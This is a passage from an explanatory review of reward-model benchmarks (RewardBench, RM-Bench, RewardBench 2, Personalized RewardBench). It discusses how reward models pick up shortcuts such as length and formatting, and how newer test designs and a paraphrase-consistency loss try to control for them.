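The swap was one of 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. Others included paraphrases, typos and misleading comments in code, such as "# bad" after every line of the correct program. Of the seven scoring models compared, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes. RewardBench scores were therefore a poor guide to which model was best, as well as being too high.

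Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. If s is the human rating and α sets the strength of the second term, the loss is the average of

( RM(x, y) − s )² + α · ( RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ) )²

On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the score of a model trained the ordinary way fell from 70.6% to 54.1% when the researchers changed the text. With the extra term, the score fell from 66.4% to 57.7%. The second model had learned to depend less on exact wording, but it scored about four points lower on the original questions.

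A different kind of cue came from the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which response was better for some of RewardBench's difficult chat questions. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, even if people would disagree with those preferences.

### Checks in newer benchmarks

RM-Bench, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues recommend instead, controls for style directly. GPT-4o writes the correct responses to the benchmark's chat questions. The incorrect responses are copies with a small error, sometimes a single changed word, and people verify both. The responses also come in concise, longer and formatted versions. In "easy" pairs the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in "hard" pairs the incorrect one is. A reward model that always preferred the longer or more elaborate response would get the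 easy pairs right and the hard ones wrong.

This design exposes large differences between reward models that Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained on different parts of their own preference data:

| Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| English (general, science and code) | 92.1 | 71.1 |
| Languages other than English | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Code only | 94.0 | 52.2 |

When both responses were concise, the English model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The code-only model had the best score on easy pairs but was close to chance on hard ones. Its annotators were told to value readable comments and good coding style, so it had learned to prefer well-presented code. That is a reasonable way to choose between two working programs, but it is a shortcut when only one works.

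*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite of TruthfulQA and increased the number of answers from two to four, with only one correct. Random guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a model is less likely to have seen them before. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

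However, adding more answers does not balance the style of right and wrong ones, and it can bring back the shortcut of picking the odd one out. In one part of the benchmark, the right answer is an ordinary response to the prompt, and the three wrong ones respond to slightly altered versions of it. A language model that sees all four together might detect that three of them have something in common, which a reward model that scores each answer separately can't do.

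The benchmark also has 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. This penalises arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, which an ordinary two-choice test can't detect because it always treats one answer as better.

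In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to make both answers equally good in general, so that they differ only in how well they meet one user's needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each of 2,830 questions, following instructions to meet the user's known criteria in one and avoid them in the other. On a five-point scale for meeting the criteria, people rated the answers written to meet them at 4.8 to 4.9 and the answers written to avoid them at 1.4 to 1.5.

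The two answers are not quite equal in general quality, though. Depending on the topic, the worse answers scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower for accuracy and 0.4 to 0.7 lower for helpfulness. Ma and colleagues report that they found no exploitable difference in style. But their main results are in effect a partial-input test, because the reward models received no information about the user, and Gemini 3 Flash still picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of pairs. They attribute this to an overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. If so, the success is legitimate, but it doesn't measure personalisation. A model that receives the user's history should therefore have to beat its own score without that history, not just the 50% expected from guessing.
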